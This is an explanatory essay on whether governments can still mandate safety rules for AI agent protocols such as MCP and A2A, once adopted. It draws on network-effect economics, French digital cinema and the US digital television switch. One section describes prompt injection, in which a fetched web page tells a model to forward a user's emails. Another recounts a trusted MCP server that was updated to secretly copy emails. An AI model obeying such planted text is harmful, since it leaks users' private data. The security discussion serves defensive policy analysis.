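# When governments can still mandate safety standards for AI agent protocols that have already won the market

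## Agent protocols, network effects and the question of timing

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with little human supervision, such as searching a database, booking a flight or sending an email. To do this, it needs to connect to other software. An AI agent protocol is a shared set of rules for what messages pass between an agent and its tools, its users or other agents, and in what form. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Within two years it had become the usual way to connect agents to tools, though no law required it. A government that wants these connections to be safer would therefore be regulating a protocol that is already widely adopted. Regulators of televisions, cars and telephones have faced the same questions of whether they could still impose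 requirements at that stage, and how much more those would cost than early ones.

### One tool call

*Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, shows how an AI application can answer a user who asks for the weather in New York. The application first sends a `tools/list` message to a server, a program that offers tools. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a description in plain English and the inputs it accepts. One of the tools, `get_weather`, takes a city name or zip code. The language model picks a tool based on the descriptions. The application then sends a `tools/call` message with the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York". The server runs its own code and returns a short text saying that it is 72°F and partly cloudy, which the model uses to write an answer.

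The model chose the tool based on a description that the server's developer wrote, and nobody programmed that choice. The application cannot observe what the server did between receiving the call and returning the text. This hardly matters for a weather query, but the same two messages can also fetch a patient's medical records.

A safety rule could apply at several points in this arrangement. The central one is the specification, the public document that defines the messages. It uses MUST for requirements, such as servers checking their inputs and controlling access, and SHOULD for recommendations, such as clients asking the user before sensitive operations and logging tool use. Neither word has legal force, and the document cannot check anyone's code. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, points to a statement in MCP's own documentation that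 the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Rewriting the specification is easy, but on its own it may therefore change little.

Developers do not have to implement the specification from scratch. Software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code libraries for the common programming languages, handle the messages for them. A safeguard or flaw in a new version of an official kit reaches everyone who builds with it. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, describe one such flaw, which the security firm OX Security disclosed in April 2026. To start a server on the user's own machine, the official kits pass a command from the client's settings to the operating system without checking it, and every server built on the kits inherits that behaviour. Anthropic replied that MCP treats those settings as trusted and that application developers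 are responsible for safeguards.

The remaining parts are the client and server programs and the registries that list servers. The application runs a small client for each server it connects to. The application is formally the "host", but host and client ship together, so "client" can stand for both. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for user consent, security policy and the boundaries between servers, while servers "should be extremely easy to build". This division matters to a regulator because the big clients come from companies that are easy to find, including Anthropic and OpenAI, while almost anyone can publish a server, and tens of thousands exist. Registries list some of them. MCP has an official open registry, and Anthropic runs a separate directory for its Claude products, with more than 950 servers according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28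 to Claude* (2026).

MCP connects an application to its tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, handles messages between independent agents. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, give the example of a restaurant whose manager agent needs an ingredient urgently. The agent checks the restaurant's inventory through MCP, then asks suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times through A2A. A supplier's agent may reply hours later with a question or a substitute. An agent makes itself known by publishing an Agent Card, a structured description of its skills, address and security requirements.

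This kind of delegation is harder to supervise than a tool call, because a tool has stated inputs and outputs, whereas the supplier's agent reasons over information the restaurant never sees and may call further tools. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a body within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. MCP joined in December 2025 and A2A in August 2026.

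### How a protocol becomes hard to leave

According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the commercial case for any such protocol is that businesses no longer have to custom-build each connection. If ten applications must each work with a hundred tools, and every pair needs its own connector, that takes a thousand connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and tool implements it once, for a total of 110 implementations.

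This creates a network effect, meaning the protocol becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. The developer who publishes the weather tool as an MCP server reaches every MCP client at once. Each new client makes publishing a server more worthwhile, and new servers do the same for building clients. Over time the two sides build up an installed base, which is all the equipment, software and users already committed to the standard. For MCP, that includes running servers, shipped applications, the kit code inside both, and what developers have learned about making them work.

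A de facto standard is a specification that most of a market follows because others do, without a legal duty to follow it. The NSA applied that term to MCP in May 2026. Bucknall and colleagues observe that third parties are free to deviate from the approved text, but that whoever writes it still holds considerable power over everyone who wants to stay compatible.

Suppose someone designs a better protocol, identical to MCP except that every server must prove its identity before a client will connect to it. If the weather developer switches alone, she loses all her clients, and a client maker that switches alone loses all its tools. Each would be willing to switch if the others did, so each waits. This is lock-in: no user gains by being the only one to leave a standard, even if all would gain by leaving together. Economists have modelled this waiting formally, and they call it excess inertia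 when the delay is inefficient.

Some types of agent protocol are less locked in than others. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) describes many other specifications for finding agents, identifying them, carrying their traffic and letting them pay. One of them, Agentic Resource Discovery, appeared only in the summer of 2026. An analyst she quotes calls it a "land grab". There has also been some consolidation, with IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merging into A2A in August 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). So a government may be late in setting standards for how agents connect to tools but still early in setting them for how agents discover one another.

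### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980) described the general form of this problem in *The social control of technology*. He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time the effects show, the technology is often too deeply embedded to control. In his summary, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but once the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a legal treatment, restates this as a tension between knowledge and control, in which the conditions that favour one tend to undermine the other.

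Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the argument behind it. Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he advised favouring technologies that stay flexible so that people can easily correct mistakes when they find them.

The second half of the dilemma fits MCP well, since the installed base grows every month. The first half fits less neatly, because much of the need was foreseeable. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of MCP did not require authentication for servers reached over the internet, and traces this to MCP's origins as a tool for a single machine. Any security engineer could have said in 2024 that internet services need authentication. *Back to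 the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same point about agents in general, noting that identity management has struggled with many of the same problems for decades.

Nobody yet knew which remedy would work. In March 2025 the specification adopted Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client register automatically with a server it has never used before. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement it correctly. By November 2025 the maintainers preferred a different method and kept the old one only as a fallback, to avoid cutting off existing software. If a law passed in spring 2025 had required Dynamic Client Registration, everyone would have been obliged to use a method that the maintainers no longer preferred by November. A law requiring only that servers identify who is calling would have stayed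 useful for longer. For agent protocols, the early uncertainty seems to be more about which mechanism to use than about whether a rule is needed.

### Replacing a standard or adding to it

A mandate is a legally binding requirement to meet a standard, including one that a government attaches to a sale, to market access or to its own purchases. There are two kinds, which work very differently once a standard has won the market. A replacement mandate requires people to abandon the standard for a different one, while an add-on mandate keeps the standard and requires an extra safety feature. The operators of ARPANET, the research network that became the early internet, carried out a replacement on 1 January 1983, when they switched off its old protocol and left TCP/IP as the only one that worked. HTTPS is an addition, because it carries the same web traffic as before inside an encrypted channel.

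A replacement mandate would require a protocol other than MCP. An add-on mandate might require every MCP server that handles personal data to check who is calling. Add-ons should usually be much cheaper, but not always. One proposed fix for the flaw that OX Security found would have kept MCP but required clients to launch only verified servers, each with a published manifest, a file declaring what the program is. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, this would have broken the launch procedure of every existing local server until its developer published a manifest. The practical test is whether compliant software can still work with noncompliant software.

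Four more terms describe how a mandate treats what already exists.

- A retrofit changes equipment or software already in use so that it meets the new requirement. For a server this may mean new code, a new release and a period in which old clients fail to connect.
- Grandfathering exempts what is already in use, so that the rule binds only what is new. It spares owners the cost of a retrofit and leaves the old weaknesses open, and attackers can seek out the old versions on purpose.
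- Lead time is the interval between announcing a mandate and its taking effect. MCP's own maintainers now allow one for voluntary changes: the Agentic AI Foundation promises at least twelve months between the formal deprecation of a feature and its earliest removal.
- A control point is one of a few parties through which most of a network passes, and through which a government can enforce a rule. Anthropic's directory is a possible example, because one company could refuse to list servers that fail a check. A server that users reach without the directory would escape, and A2A prescribes no single global registry at all.

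### The safety requirements at issue

Five requirements recur in the proposals for making agent connections safer: authentication of servers, verifiable agent identity, limited and revocable permissions, activity logs, and verified tool software. Two US government documents from 2026, the NSA's guidance and a NIST draft, discuss most of them, but neither is binding. The NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks industry how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

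Authentication should let a client confirm that it has reached the genuine server, and the server should require credentials before it runs a tool. About two in five of the live remote servers that Zhou and colleagues found required none. Most of those they then sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database, left open by mistake.

Verifiable identity would let a service check which agent is calling it. People commonly give agents their passwords, so the service cannot tell the agent from its owner. A NIST paper proposes that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. A2A partly supports this by letting developers cryptographically sign an Agent Card so that others can detect tampering. The signature does not show that the agent is competent or honest.

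Permissions should cover only what the task needs and be revocable. The NSA cites the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Users gave the server blanket access, so a malicious or compromised tool could read private projects and publish their contents in public ones. MCP relies on access tokens, strings of characters that work for whoever holds them. According to the NSA, the core specification sets no rules for revoking or renewing these tokens, so a stolen one can stay useful for a long time.

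Logs let an investigator establish which agent called which tool, with what inputs and on whose authority, which is hard to reconstruct without them. They do not directly prevent harm. The NSA found that many MCP implementations record little or nothing. Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could keep logs that nobody can alter without detection, and how to trace each action back to a human authorization.

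The last requirement, verified tool software, means checking the program behind the tool and each later version of it. Approval at installation is not enough. The developer of an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark built up trust over fifteen versions, then added a hidden instruction that copied users' emails to an outside address. The official registry has postponed scanning servers' code.

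These requirements fall on different parts of the system. A client can refuse an unauthenticated server, and a registry can scan code, but only the service that issued a token can cancel it. A mandate on one part may therefore accomplish little until others change too.

### Weaknesses that belong to the models

Suppose the weather server meets all five requirements, but the forecast it fetches from a public website contains a sentence telling the reader to forward the user's recent emails to a stranger. A language model takes in data and instructions as the same kind of text, so it may obey. This attack, called prompt injection, can succeed even though the server is genuine and its code is clean, and the log would record the theft but not prevent it. Booth and colleagues rightly list prompt injection separately from their questions on identity, authorization and logging. The Model Context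 Protocol documentation lets each application decide how to use its model, so the protocol has no place for a rule that would fix the weakness.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to phishing, in which the network works as designed but the user is fooled. They add that human gullibility is fairly stable, while developers update models every few months, so the weakness keeps changing and may shrink without any change to the protocol. They judge authentication, authorization and verification essential but "unlikely to be sufficient".

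Protocol rules can still limit the damage. An agent that has no permission to send email cannot forward any, whatever it has read on a web page. Human approval is a weaker barrier than it looks. MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

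## What standards economics says about when to intervene

Since the mid-1980s, economists have modelled situations like that of a weather-tool developer and a client maker who would each leave MCP if the other did. The early models explain why firms stay with a standard or abandon it. Economists later added a government to the models to study when it should step in, and found that this depends heavily on what the government knows and how far ahead it looks.

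### Two firms deciding whether to switch

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked in 1985 whether the benefits of compatibility could trap an industry in a standard when a better one was available. They found that this cannot happen if the firms have identical preferences and each knows what the others want.

Suppose two companies share an old protocol worth 5 to each. A new protocol would be worth 8 to each if both used it, but only 2 to a company that used it alone. A company left alone on the old protocol would get 3. The first company can predict that if it switches, the second will follow, because the second would get 8 by switching and only 3 by staying. So the first company switches, and the government doesn't need to intervene.

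In theory, the argument extends to any number of firms, but Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, trust it much less when there are many. With a thousand firms, the first mover must believe that the second will reason correctly about the third, and so on, and people don't do this reliably. A large firm does not need most of this chain of reasoning, because its move alone changes what is best for everyone else. So MCP's biggest client makers could probably lead a change that thousands of server developers could not start by themselves.

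Farrell and Saloner then dropped the assumption that firms know one another's preferences, which made the trap possible. Suppose the first company thinks there is only a 40% chance that the second would follow. Switching now has an expected value of 4.4 (0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2), which is less than the 5 it gets by staying. If the second company has the same doubts, both stay, even though each would switch if the other went first and both would be better off on the new protocol. Farrell and Saloner also found that talking does not necessarily solve the problem when firms' preferences are private.

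This argument supports government action, but not necessarily a mandate. If the only obstacle is doubt about whether others will follow, a public commitment from a few large buyers might remove it, and the government can be one of those buyers.

### What an installed base changes

In the two-company example, both companies are free to switch. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers a market where some users have already committed to the old technology and the transition has to be gradual. The first users of the new standard suffer most from the temporary incompatibility, since there are few others to connect to. Later users benefit without sharing that burden. The switch may therefore start too late or never, which is excess inertia.

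Newcomers can also make the opposite mistake, which Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum. They adopt a new standard even though users of the old one lose more than the newcomers gain, because they have no reason to count that loss. Suppose there are 100 existing users who cannot switch and 50 newcomers who choose together. Every user values each fellow user at 0.01, and the new standard is worth an extra 1.2 to each newcomer. A newcomer would get 1.5 from the old standard, with its network of 150, and 1.2 plus 0.5, or 1.7, from the new one. The newcomers therefore choose the new standard and gain 0.2 each, or 10 in total. Each existing user loses the 0.5 that the newcomers would have added, or 50 in total.

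Widespread use of an old standard therefore doesn't prove that a market is stuck. Users may stay because nobody will switch first, or because the costs of switching exceed the benefits. A government has to find out which explanation applies, and it can't do that by counting users.

A government should also be careful about what it says in public. Farrell and Saloner found that announcing a product before it exists can decide whether a new standard succeeds, and Farrell and Klemperer cite a study finding that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, delayed the adoption of DVD players. An official hint that a protocol may become compulsory could plausibly lead buyers to hold off in the same way, for years before any law passes.

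### A government that watches the lead

Neither of Farrell and Saloner's articles gives a rule for when to act. Such a rule later grew out of work by the economist Brian Arthur. In a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur showed that chance events early in a contest between two technologies need not average out and can decide which one wins. In *Standards battles and public policy* (2007), Cabral and Kretschmer added a government to the version of this model that Arthur published in 1989.

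Two standards compete, and no company owns either. One new adopter arrives in each period and picks a standard. She gets *v + wn*, where *v* is what the standard is worth to her on its own, *n* is the number of people already using it and *w* is the strength of the network effect. Her favourite standard has a *v* of 1 and the other a *v* of 0. She considers only how many people use each standard now, not what later adopters will do.

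At first people follow their own tastes. Once one standard's lead exceeds 1/*w*, even people who prefer the other one choose the leader. With *w* = 0.05, that means a lead of more than 20 adopters. If standard A is 21 ahead, a person who prefers B gives up 1 by choosing A but gains 21 × 0.05 = 1.05 from its larger network. From then on everybody picks A, so its lead keeps growing and the market is locked in. Arthur and two co-authors had proved that this is certain to happen eventually.

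One of the standards is better, meaning that more than half of all adopters prefer it. The government knows that one is better but not which one. It can intervene once, by forcing some number of the next adoptions to go to the standard it chooses. Cabral and Kretschmer interpret this intervention as a subsidy or as the government's own purchases.

An impatient government, which cares only about people using the standards now, should support the leading standard. Suppose A has 12 more users than B and the next adopter prefers B. If she takes A instead, existing users as a whole gain 0.6 more than if she takes B, or 0.05 for each of A's 12 extra users. She loses 0.4, since she gives up 1 by taking the standard she likes less and gets 0.6 back from the larger network. The net gain is 0.2, so the government pushes her towards A. It has no reason to delay, since it puts no value on learning which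 standard is better.

A patient government cares about everyone who will adopt in the future, so it wants the market to end up with the better standard. Each free choice gives it some information about which standard is better. It should therefore let people choose until the lead reaches the threshold of 1/*w*, the last moment before lock-in, and then force enough adoptions of the trailing standard to halve the lead. With *w* = 0.05, it waits for a lead of 20 and forces 10 adoptions.

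The government would learn nothing by waiting longer, because after lock-in everyone picks the leading standard whatever they prefer. It halves the lead instead of erasing it because the leading standard is more likely to be the better one. If it is better, it will usually win again from a lead of 10, and if it got ahead by luck, the other standard has a second chance.

Cabral and Kretschmer's formulas can put a number on this. Suppose that 52% of adopters prefer the better standard and that *w* is 0.05.

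| Lead at which the government acts | Forced adoptions of the laggard | Chance that the better standard wins |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 83% |
| 10 | 5 | 85% |
| 16 | 8 | 87% |
| 20 | 10 | 89% |

Waiting helps, but only by about five percentage points in total. If 60% of adopters prefer the better standard, the market adopts it more than 99.9% of the time without intervention. Intervention makes the most difference when adopters are almost evenly split, which in this model is also when a wrong outcome disappoints the fewest people.

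Real governments fall between the two extremes. Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that a moderately patient government may do best to favour neither standard. They think the right degree of patience depends mostly on the technology. Colour television in the 1950s was likely to last for decades, so a government should have thought about future viewers. Digital audio tape had a short life ahead of it, so existing users deserved more weight.

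A government also cannot calculate the patient rule's threshold, because nobody can observe *w*. The threshold may come earlier than the formula implies, because real adopters do think about the future. As Farrell and Klemperer point out, a small early lead can decide the contest if people expect the leading standard to stay ahead. And a legislature that needs two years to pass a law cannot wait until the last moment before lock-in, since it would have to start while the outcome was still open. The rule is therefore better read as a reason to keep a contest going while it is still informative than as a way of choosing a date to intervene.

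Cabral and Kretschmer's cases show mixed results. European authorities mandated a single standard for second-generation mobile phones very early, while the US regulator left the choice to the market. Europeans adopted mobile phones faster at first and could use them across networks more easily. Those advantages had faded by the third generation, whose competing standards were all based on CDMA, the technology that had survived competition in the US market.

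Two other cases show that early public support for one technology can have lasting effects, intended or not. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines while about a dozen reactor designs were still in play. By the time a civilian market emerged, it was already locked in to light water, which the economist Robin Cowan judged inferior to other designs. The US Department of Agriculture sponsored one pest control method for a limited period, and farmers stayed with it permanently. Cowan and a co-author judged that outcome the best available.

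### Narrow windows, blind giants and the value of waiting

The economic historian Paul David described the same difficulty twenty years earlier in an essay called *Narrow Windows, Blind Giants, and Angry Orphans*. The window is the short period near the start of a contest when a small push can still change the result. The blind giants are public agencies, which have the most power over the outcome just when they know least about which outcome to want. The orphans are the users left with the losing technology. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma. In a separate 1987 essay, David suggested that policy could "try to delay the market from committing". Cabral and Kretschmer regard their result for a patient government as broadly consistent with his advice.

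It matters that the government keeps the choice of standard open, because nobody else has much reason to. The benefit goes to people who arrive later, and early adopters tend to ignore it. Farrell and Klemperer ask who in 1888 could have persuaded typists to wait for a better keyboard, or to use a variety of keyboards in the meantime. August Dvorak patented his rival layout in the 1930s, so the people who stood to gain were not yet typing, and in practice markets do not let future users pay current ones to wait.

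A government's own rules can close off choices too. If a rule makes firms spend money they cannot recover, the government gives up the chance to learn more before they spend it. Economists call that chance an option, and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out its value. Robert Pindyck analyzed this problem for environmental policy in 2000.

Suppose a government is considering a rule that servers must use a particular authentication method. Compliance would cost the industry 10. The method is equally likely to prove sound, which would make the rule worth 30 over its lifetime, or useless, and everyone will know which in a year. Acting now is worth 5 on average (half of 30, minus 10), so the rule passes the usual test. If the government waits a year, the industry spends the 10 only if the method is sound. Suppose waiting also loses 4 of the 30, the benefit that would have come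 in the first year. A sound method then yields a net 16 (26 minus 10), so waiting is worth 8 on average and is the better choice.

The result reverses when delay does enough damage. If the first year's protection were worth 12 instead of 4, waiting would be worth only 4, and the government should act at once. In Pindyck's analysis, money spent on compliance is irreversible, which favours waiting, but so is some environmental harm, which favours acting early. A leak of medical records is also irreversible, because nobody can make the records private again.

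In the example, the option to wait is valuable because the rule names a method that may turn out to be wrong. Regulators would give up much less by acting early if the rule required only that servers identify their callers, without specifying how.

*Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy*, a 2025 post, reports that people who work on internet standards commonly give similar advice. They recommend that lawmakers not write a standard into law until some market adoption has shown that it works. Until then, lawmakers should only hint that a standard serving a certain goal would be useful. This approach depends on some group choosing to write the standard and wanting roughly what the government wants.

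### What delay cost French cinemas

The models show that excess inertia can happen, but not how large it is, and few economists have tried to measure it. *Estimating the Costs of Standardization* (Caoui, 2022) estimates it for the change from 35mm film to digital projection in French cinemas between 2005 and 2013.

A cinema with a digital projector needed digital films to show, and a distributor needed enough digital cinemas to make a digital release worthwhile. Both had good reasons to switch. A film print cost between $1,500 and $2,500, while a digital copy fitted on a $50 hard drive, and cinemas could manage without skilled projectionists. But the list price of a projector fell from €88,000 in 2005 to €40,000 in 2012, so some of the delay was sensible.

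To separate the two kinds of delay, Caoui built a dynamic game, a model in which firms make repeated decisions while considering what other firms are likely to do. He had counts of each cinema's digital screens at 13 dates, about six months apart. He estimated the model on 399 cinemas with at least four screens, leaving out smaller ones because public subsidies largely determined when they converted. In each period, a cinema chooses how many screens to convert based on the current price, the lower price it expects later and the share of films available in digital form. That share rises as more screens across the country go digital.

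Caoui inferred from these choices that a digital screen was worth an average of about €4,900 to a cinema every six months. That is plausible, since a projectionist's minimum pay over the same period was €9,000 and cinemas still needed someone to operate the digital projectors.

He then simulated two alternative histories. In the first, a planner decides when each cinema converts to maximise the cinemas' joint profits, while distributors react as they did in reality. In the second, distributors must also offer every film in digital form from 2005. The cinemas' net gain from going digital was €76 million in the simulated market outcome, €82 million with the planner alone, and €91 million with both the planner and the requirement on distributors.

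The market outcome was thus 16% below the best of the three. Caoui attributes 41% of that loss to network externalities between cinemas, because each ignored how its own projectors helped the others by making digital releases more worthwhile. The remaining 59% came from the distributors, many of whom probably held back because they could not tell whether others would go digital. He did not estimate this share directly but got it by subtracting the first.

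In the simulation, a mandate on digital distribution recovers the whole 16%, partly by definition, because Caoui measures the loss against the mandate. But he also checked whether the mandate would simply have shifted the cost to distributors, and found that they would have gained too. A subsidy covering a quarter of each cinema's conversion costs raised net profits by about 8%, compared with 19% for the mandate. Larger subsidies reduced net profits because cinemas bought projectors when prices were still high.

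Most of the delay came early. The market reached 10% digital screens 0.8 to 3 years later than in the two simulated histories, but reached 90% only four to six months later. A mandate in 2011 would probably have done little to speed up adoption.

In some ways this was an easy case for a mandate. Engineers had spent 2000 to 2004 agreeing on the digital standard, so a government was unlikely to pick the wrong one. The simulated mandate also let film continue, since distributors had to supply digital copies alongside film prints and each cinema could choose when to convert. The closest equivalent for agent protocols would be to require the few large client makers to support a more secure way of connecting alongside the existing one, and let server developers move in their own time.

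### How common is lock-in?

Some economists think this theory describes something that rarely happens. The argument has mostly been about the QWERTY keyboard. David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won through small historical accidents, such as a prominent typing contest won by an exceptional typist who happened to use it, and that it survived even though Dvorak's layout was better.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that nobody had shown QWERTY to be much worse. They considered the technical evidence mixed and weak, and thought any disadvantage might be only a few per cent. If so, typists who already know QWERTY are right not to retrain, and lock-in is not needed to explain why they keep using it. They also disputed that Betamax was better than VHS, and argued that the winners in computer software were generally the products that reviewers rated highest. In 1995 they proposed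 a stricter test for policy. Even if history influenced the result, a market has failed only if people could have known at the time of a better and feasible alternative.

Daniel Spulber, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in 2008 that network effects give no general reason to expect a market to get stuck because users fail to coordinate. He argued that small groups can agree on what to use, and that firms can bring large groups together through pricing and marketing.

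Farrell and Klemperer answer the point about QWERTY with a calculation. If typists spend a fifth of their working time typing and QWERTY slows them by 5%, it costs them about 1% of their earnings. New typists have nothing to unlearn, yet they choose QWERTY, so the network effect must be worth at least 1% of earnings to them. Most people would expect this effect to be tiny, because typists mostly use their own keyboard or their employer's. If even this network effect can keep a slightly worse design in place, stronger ones could do the same for much worse designs. The calculation depends on the 5% disadvantage, which Liebowitz and Margolis doubt.

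Farrell and Klemperer cite Timothy Bresnahan's finding that, in software, quality decided the winner only in rare periods when the market was open. Between those periods, high quality was necessary but not sufficient. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that his critics had misread him. He had claimed that outcomes depend on history, not that they are always inefficient. For policy, he wanted economists to ask whether "now" is the time to intervene in a particular market.

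The sceptics seem to have the stronger case on keyboards, where there is little evidence of a large loss. French cinemas are harder for them to explain. Distributors there had contracts to pay about half the cost of cinemas' projectors, the kind of private arrangement Spulber relies on, and a 2010 law made those contributions compulsory. In Caoui's model, the loss is still 16% with the contributions included. But French cinemas had all gone digital by about 2014, so this was a delay rather than a permanent trap. Delay may be the more useful thing to worry about with MCP, since a few years is a long time to leave servers open to anyone.

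Even economists who take lock-in seriously are wary of the strongest remedy, a government-mandated standard. Farrell and Klemperer think that governments "wisely" seldom displace an established standard on the grounds that it is inefficient. When governments do change a standard, it is usually one they imposed themselves, such as a currency or the side of the road people drive on. Farrell and Klemperer prefer policies that make it easier for rivals to connect to the winning product. They see the best case for a compulsory standard where technical progress is unlikely, which is not true of agent protocols in 2026.

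### When the mandate amends the winner

Almost all of this work is about choosing between rival standards, A and B, where lock-in means it is too late for B to win. An add-on mandate keeps A and changes it. For example, a rule that every MCP server must check who is calling does not involve supporting a trailing standard, and crossing the threshold of 1/*w* does not make the rule impossible. Lock-in may even make such a rule more effective, because one requirement then reaches nearly the whole market and developers cannot easily avoid it by switching protocols.

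Some of the results still apply. If a safeguard works only when both sides have it, developers face Farrell and Saloner's waiting problem again within a single standard. Server developers gain nothing from signing their software until clients check the signatures, and clients have nothing to check until server developers sign. A mandate on either side could end the waiting, as the requirement on distributors did in Caoui's simulation. Waiting to regulate also still has value when the rule names a particular method.

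Amending a standard can also split its users. *The neo-Luddite's lament* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2000) studies software whose new version can read old files but produces files the old version cannot read. Everyone who upgrades makes the old version less useful to those who have not. A company with a monopoly may therefore issue more upgrades than is good for its users as a whole. A security rule that stops old clients from connecting to new servers would do the same kind of harm to users who had not upgraded, and a government that revised its rule every year would do that harm repeatedly.

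The models also leave out the main reason for a safety mandate, which is harm to people who did not adopt the technology. Cabral and Kretschmer count only the benefits to adopters, and Caoui counts only the profits of cinemas. A patient whose medical records leak through an unprotected server may never have heard of MCP, and *v + wn* does not include her loss. Developers could agree on the protocol that suits them best and still choose one that is too weak to protect her. A government might then have good reason to intervene even in a market with no excess inertia, but it could not use these models to work out how much delay she should have to accept.

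## Digital television: replacing a standard in every home

American television is a rare case of a government replacing an established standard, one it had imposed itself. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, approved the country's analogue standard in 1941 and chose a digital replacement in December 1996. Full-power stations shut off their last analogue signals on 12 June 2009. After that, a set with an antenna and only an analogue tuner needed a converter box to receive those stations.

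### Why everyone waited

The new standard, called ATSC after the industry committee that wrote it, did not work with existing sets. The government therefore lent each station a second channel so that it could broadcast in both formats for some years. The government planned to take one channel back for emergency services and mobile networks. Congress set 31 December 2006 as the target, but a market could keep its analogue stations until 85% of its homes could receive digital ones.

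By 2002 few markets looked likely to pass that test in time. According to the FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2002), almost a third of stations were transmitting digitally and their signals reached more than 86% of the country. But Americans bought only about 200,000 digital tuners in 2001, enough for 0.2% of households, while they were buying 25 million analogue sets a year.

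A tuner box cost $500 or more, and viewers had little reason to buy one while few programmes used it. Broadcasters could not sell advertising around digital programmes that hardly anyone could see. A set maker that built in a tuner would add about $200 to the price, and competitors could undercut it by leaving the tuner out. This is excess inertia among three groups instead of two. The 85% test probably made the inertia worse, because anyone who expected slow adoption could expect the deadline to slip.

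The Consumer Electronics Association (CEA), the trade body for television makers, saw no problem that needed fixing. In 2001, Americans had bought more than 1.3 million "DTV-ready" sets, which could display digital pictures but had no tuner to receive digital broadcasts. The CEA thought buyers wanted them for DVDs and satellite television and cared less about broadcasts. The FCC took the same sales as a sign that people wanted digital television but the industry was not giving them the means to receive it. The sales were consistent with both views, because shops offered only 23 models with a built-in digital tuner and 384 without one.

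The case for a mandate also rested on benefits to people other than viewers. Commissioner Kathleen Abernathy wrote that the switch had "never been a marketplace transition", because Congress had ordered it and wanted the old channels for other uses. The people who would benefit from better emergency radio were not choosing between television sets, so sales figures did not reflect their interests.

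### A law from 1962

The FCC could act because Congress had dealt with a similar problem forty years earlier, when few sets could receive the newer ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels. A Senate committee described a "vicious cycle" in which the public would not buy UHF sets until stations offered attractive programmes, and stations could not pay for programmes without an audience. The All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962 allowed the FCC to require that sets receive every television channel, and the FCC required this of new sets from 30 April 1964.

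The rule exempted every set already in a home. Roughly three-quarters of television households could receive UHF by 1970 and about nine in ten by the mid-1970s, so homes without it took around a decade to become rare. Nobody needed to hurry these households, because the older stations kept broadcasting and old sets worked as well as before. The wait hurt the UHF stations, which could not reach viewers with old sets.

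Set makers had predicted that requiring UHF tuners would raise prices by 14%. The FCC's chairman in 2002, Michael Powell, pointed out that prices fell after the law passed. But they might have fallen further without the tuners. Thomson, the largest seller of sets in the country, argued that UHF was a poor guide because it had only extended a tuner's range, while digital reception needed many new chips.

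The CEA argued that a law from 1962 could not cover digital signals, which did not exist then. The FCC replied that the Act covers "all frequencies" used for television and mentions no transmission technology. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2003. About 13% of households still received broadcasts over the air at the time, according to TV Tech's *Appeals court lets DTV tuner mandate stand*. If the law had covered only analogue UHF tuners, the FCC would probably have had to ask Congress for a new one.

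### The tuner order

In August 2002 the FCC ordered manufacturers to put digital tuners in new sets, starting with the largest. It later brought forward the deadline for mid-sized sets and then extended the rule to the smallest.

| New equipment | Deadline set in 2002 | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 36 inches and larger | Half by July 2004, all by July 2005 | Unchanged |
| 25 to 35 inches | Half by July 2005, all by July 2006 | All by March 2006 |
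| 13 to 24 inches | All by July 2007 | All by March 2007 |
| Under 13 inches | Exempt | All by March 2007 |
| Video and DVD recorders with tuners | All by July 2007 | All by March 2007 |

The largest sets were expensive, and their prices were falling by $100 to $800 a year, so adding a $200 tuner might not raise their prices at all. The CEA estimated that the same tuner would double or triple the price of sets of 20 inches or less, which made up 40% of sales. The phase-in gave makers of small sets five years for the tuner's cost to fall. Every deadline in the original order fell on 1 July, around when manufacturers bring out new models. The order also let manufacturers choose the picture quality, as long as the set could show a usable picture from any digital broadcast.

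By itself, the digital tuner requirement was an add-on mandate, because new sets kept their analogue tuners and old sets went on working. It became part of a replacement only because Congress also intended to end analogue broadcasting. The two timetables did not match. Under the 2002 schedule, a shop could still sell a small analogue-only set six months after the target date for the switch-off.

The order also could not have replaced the existing sets in time. Americans owned 267 million and bought about 25 million a year, so replacing them all would have taken more than ten years.

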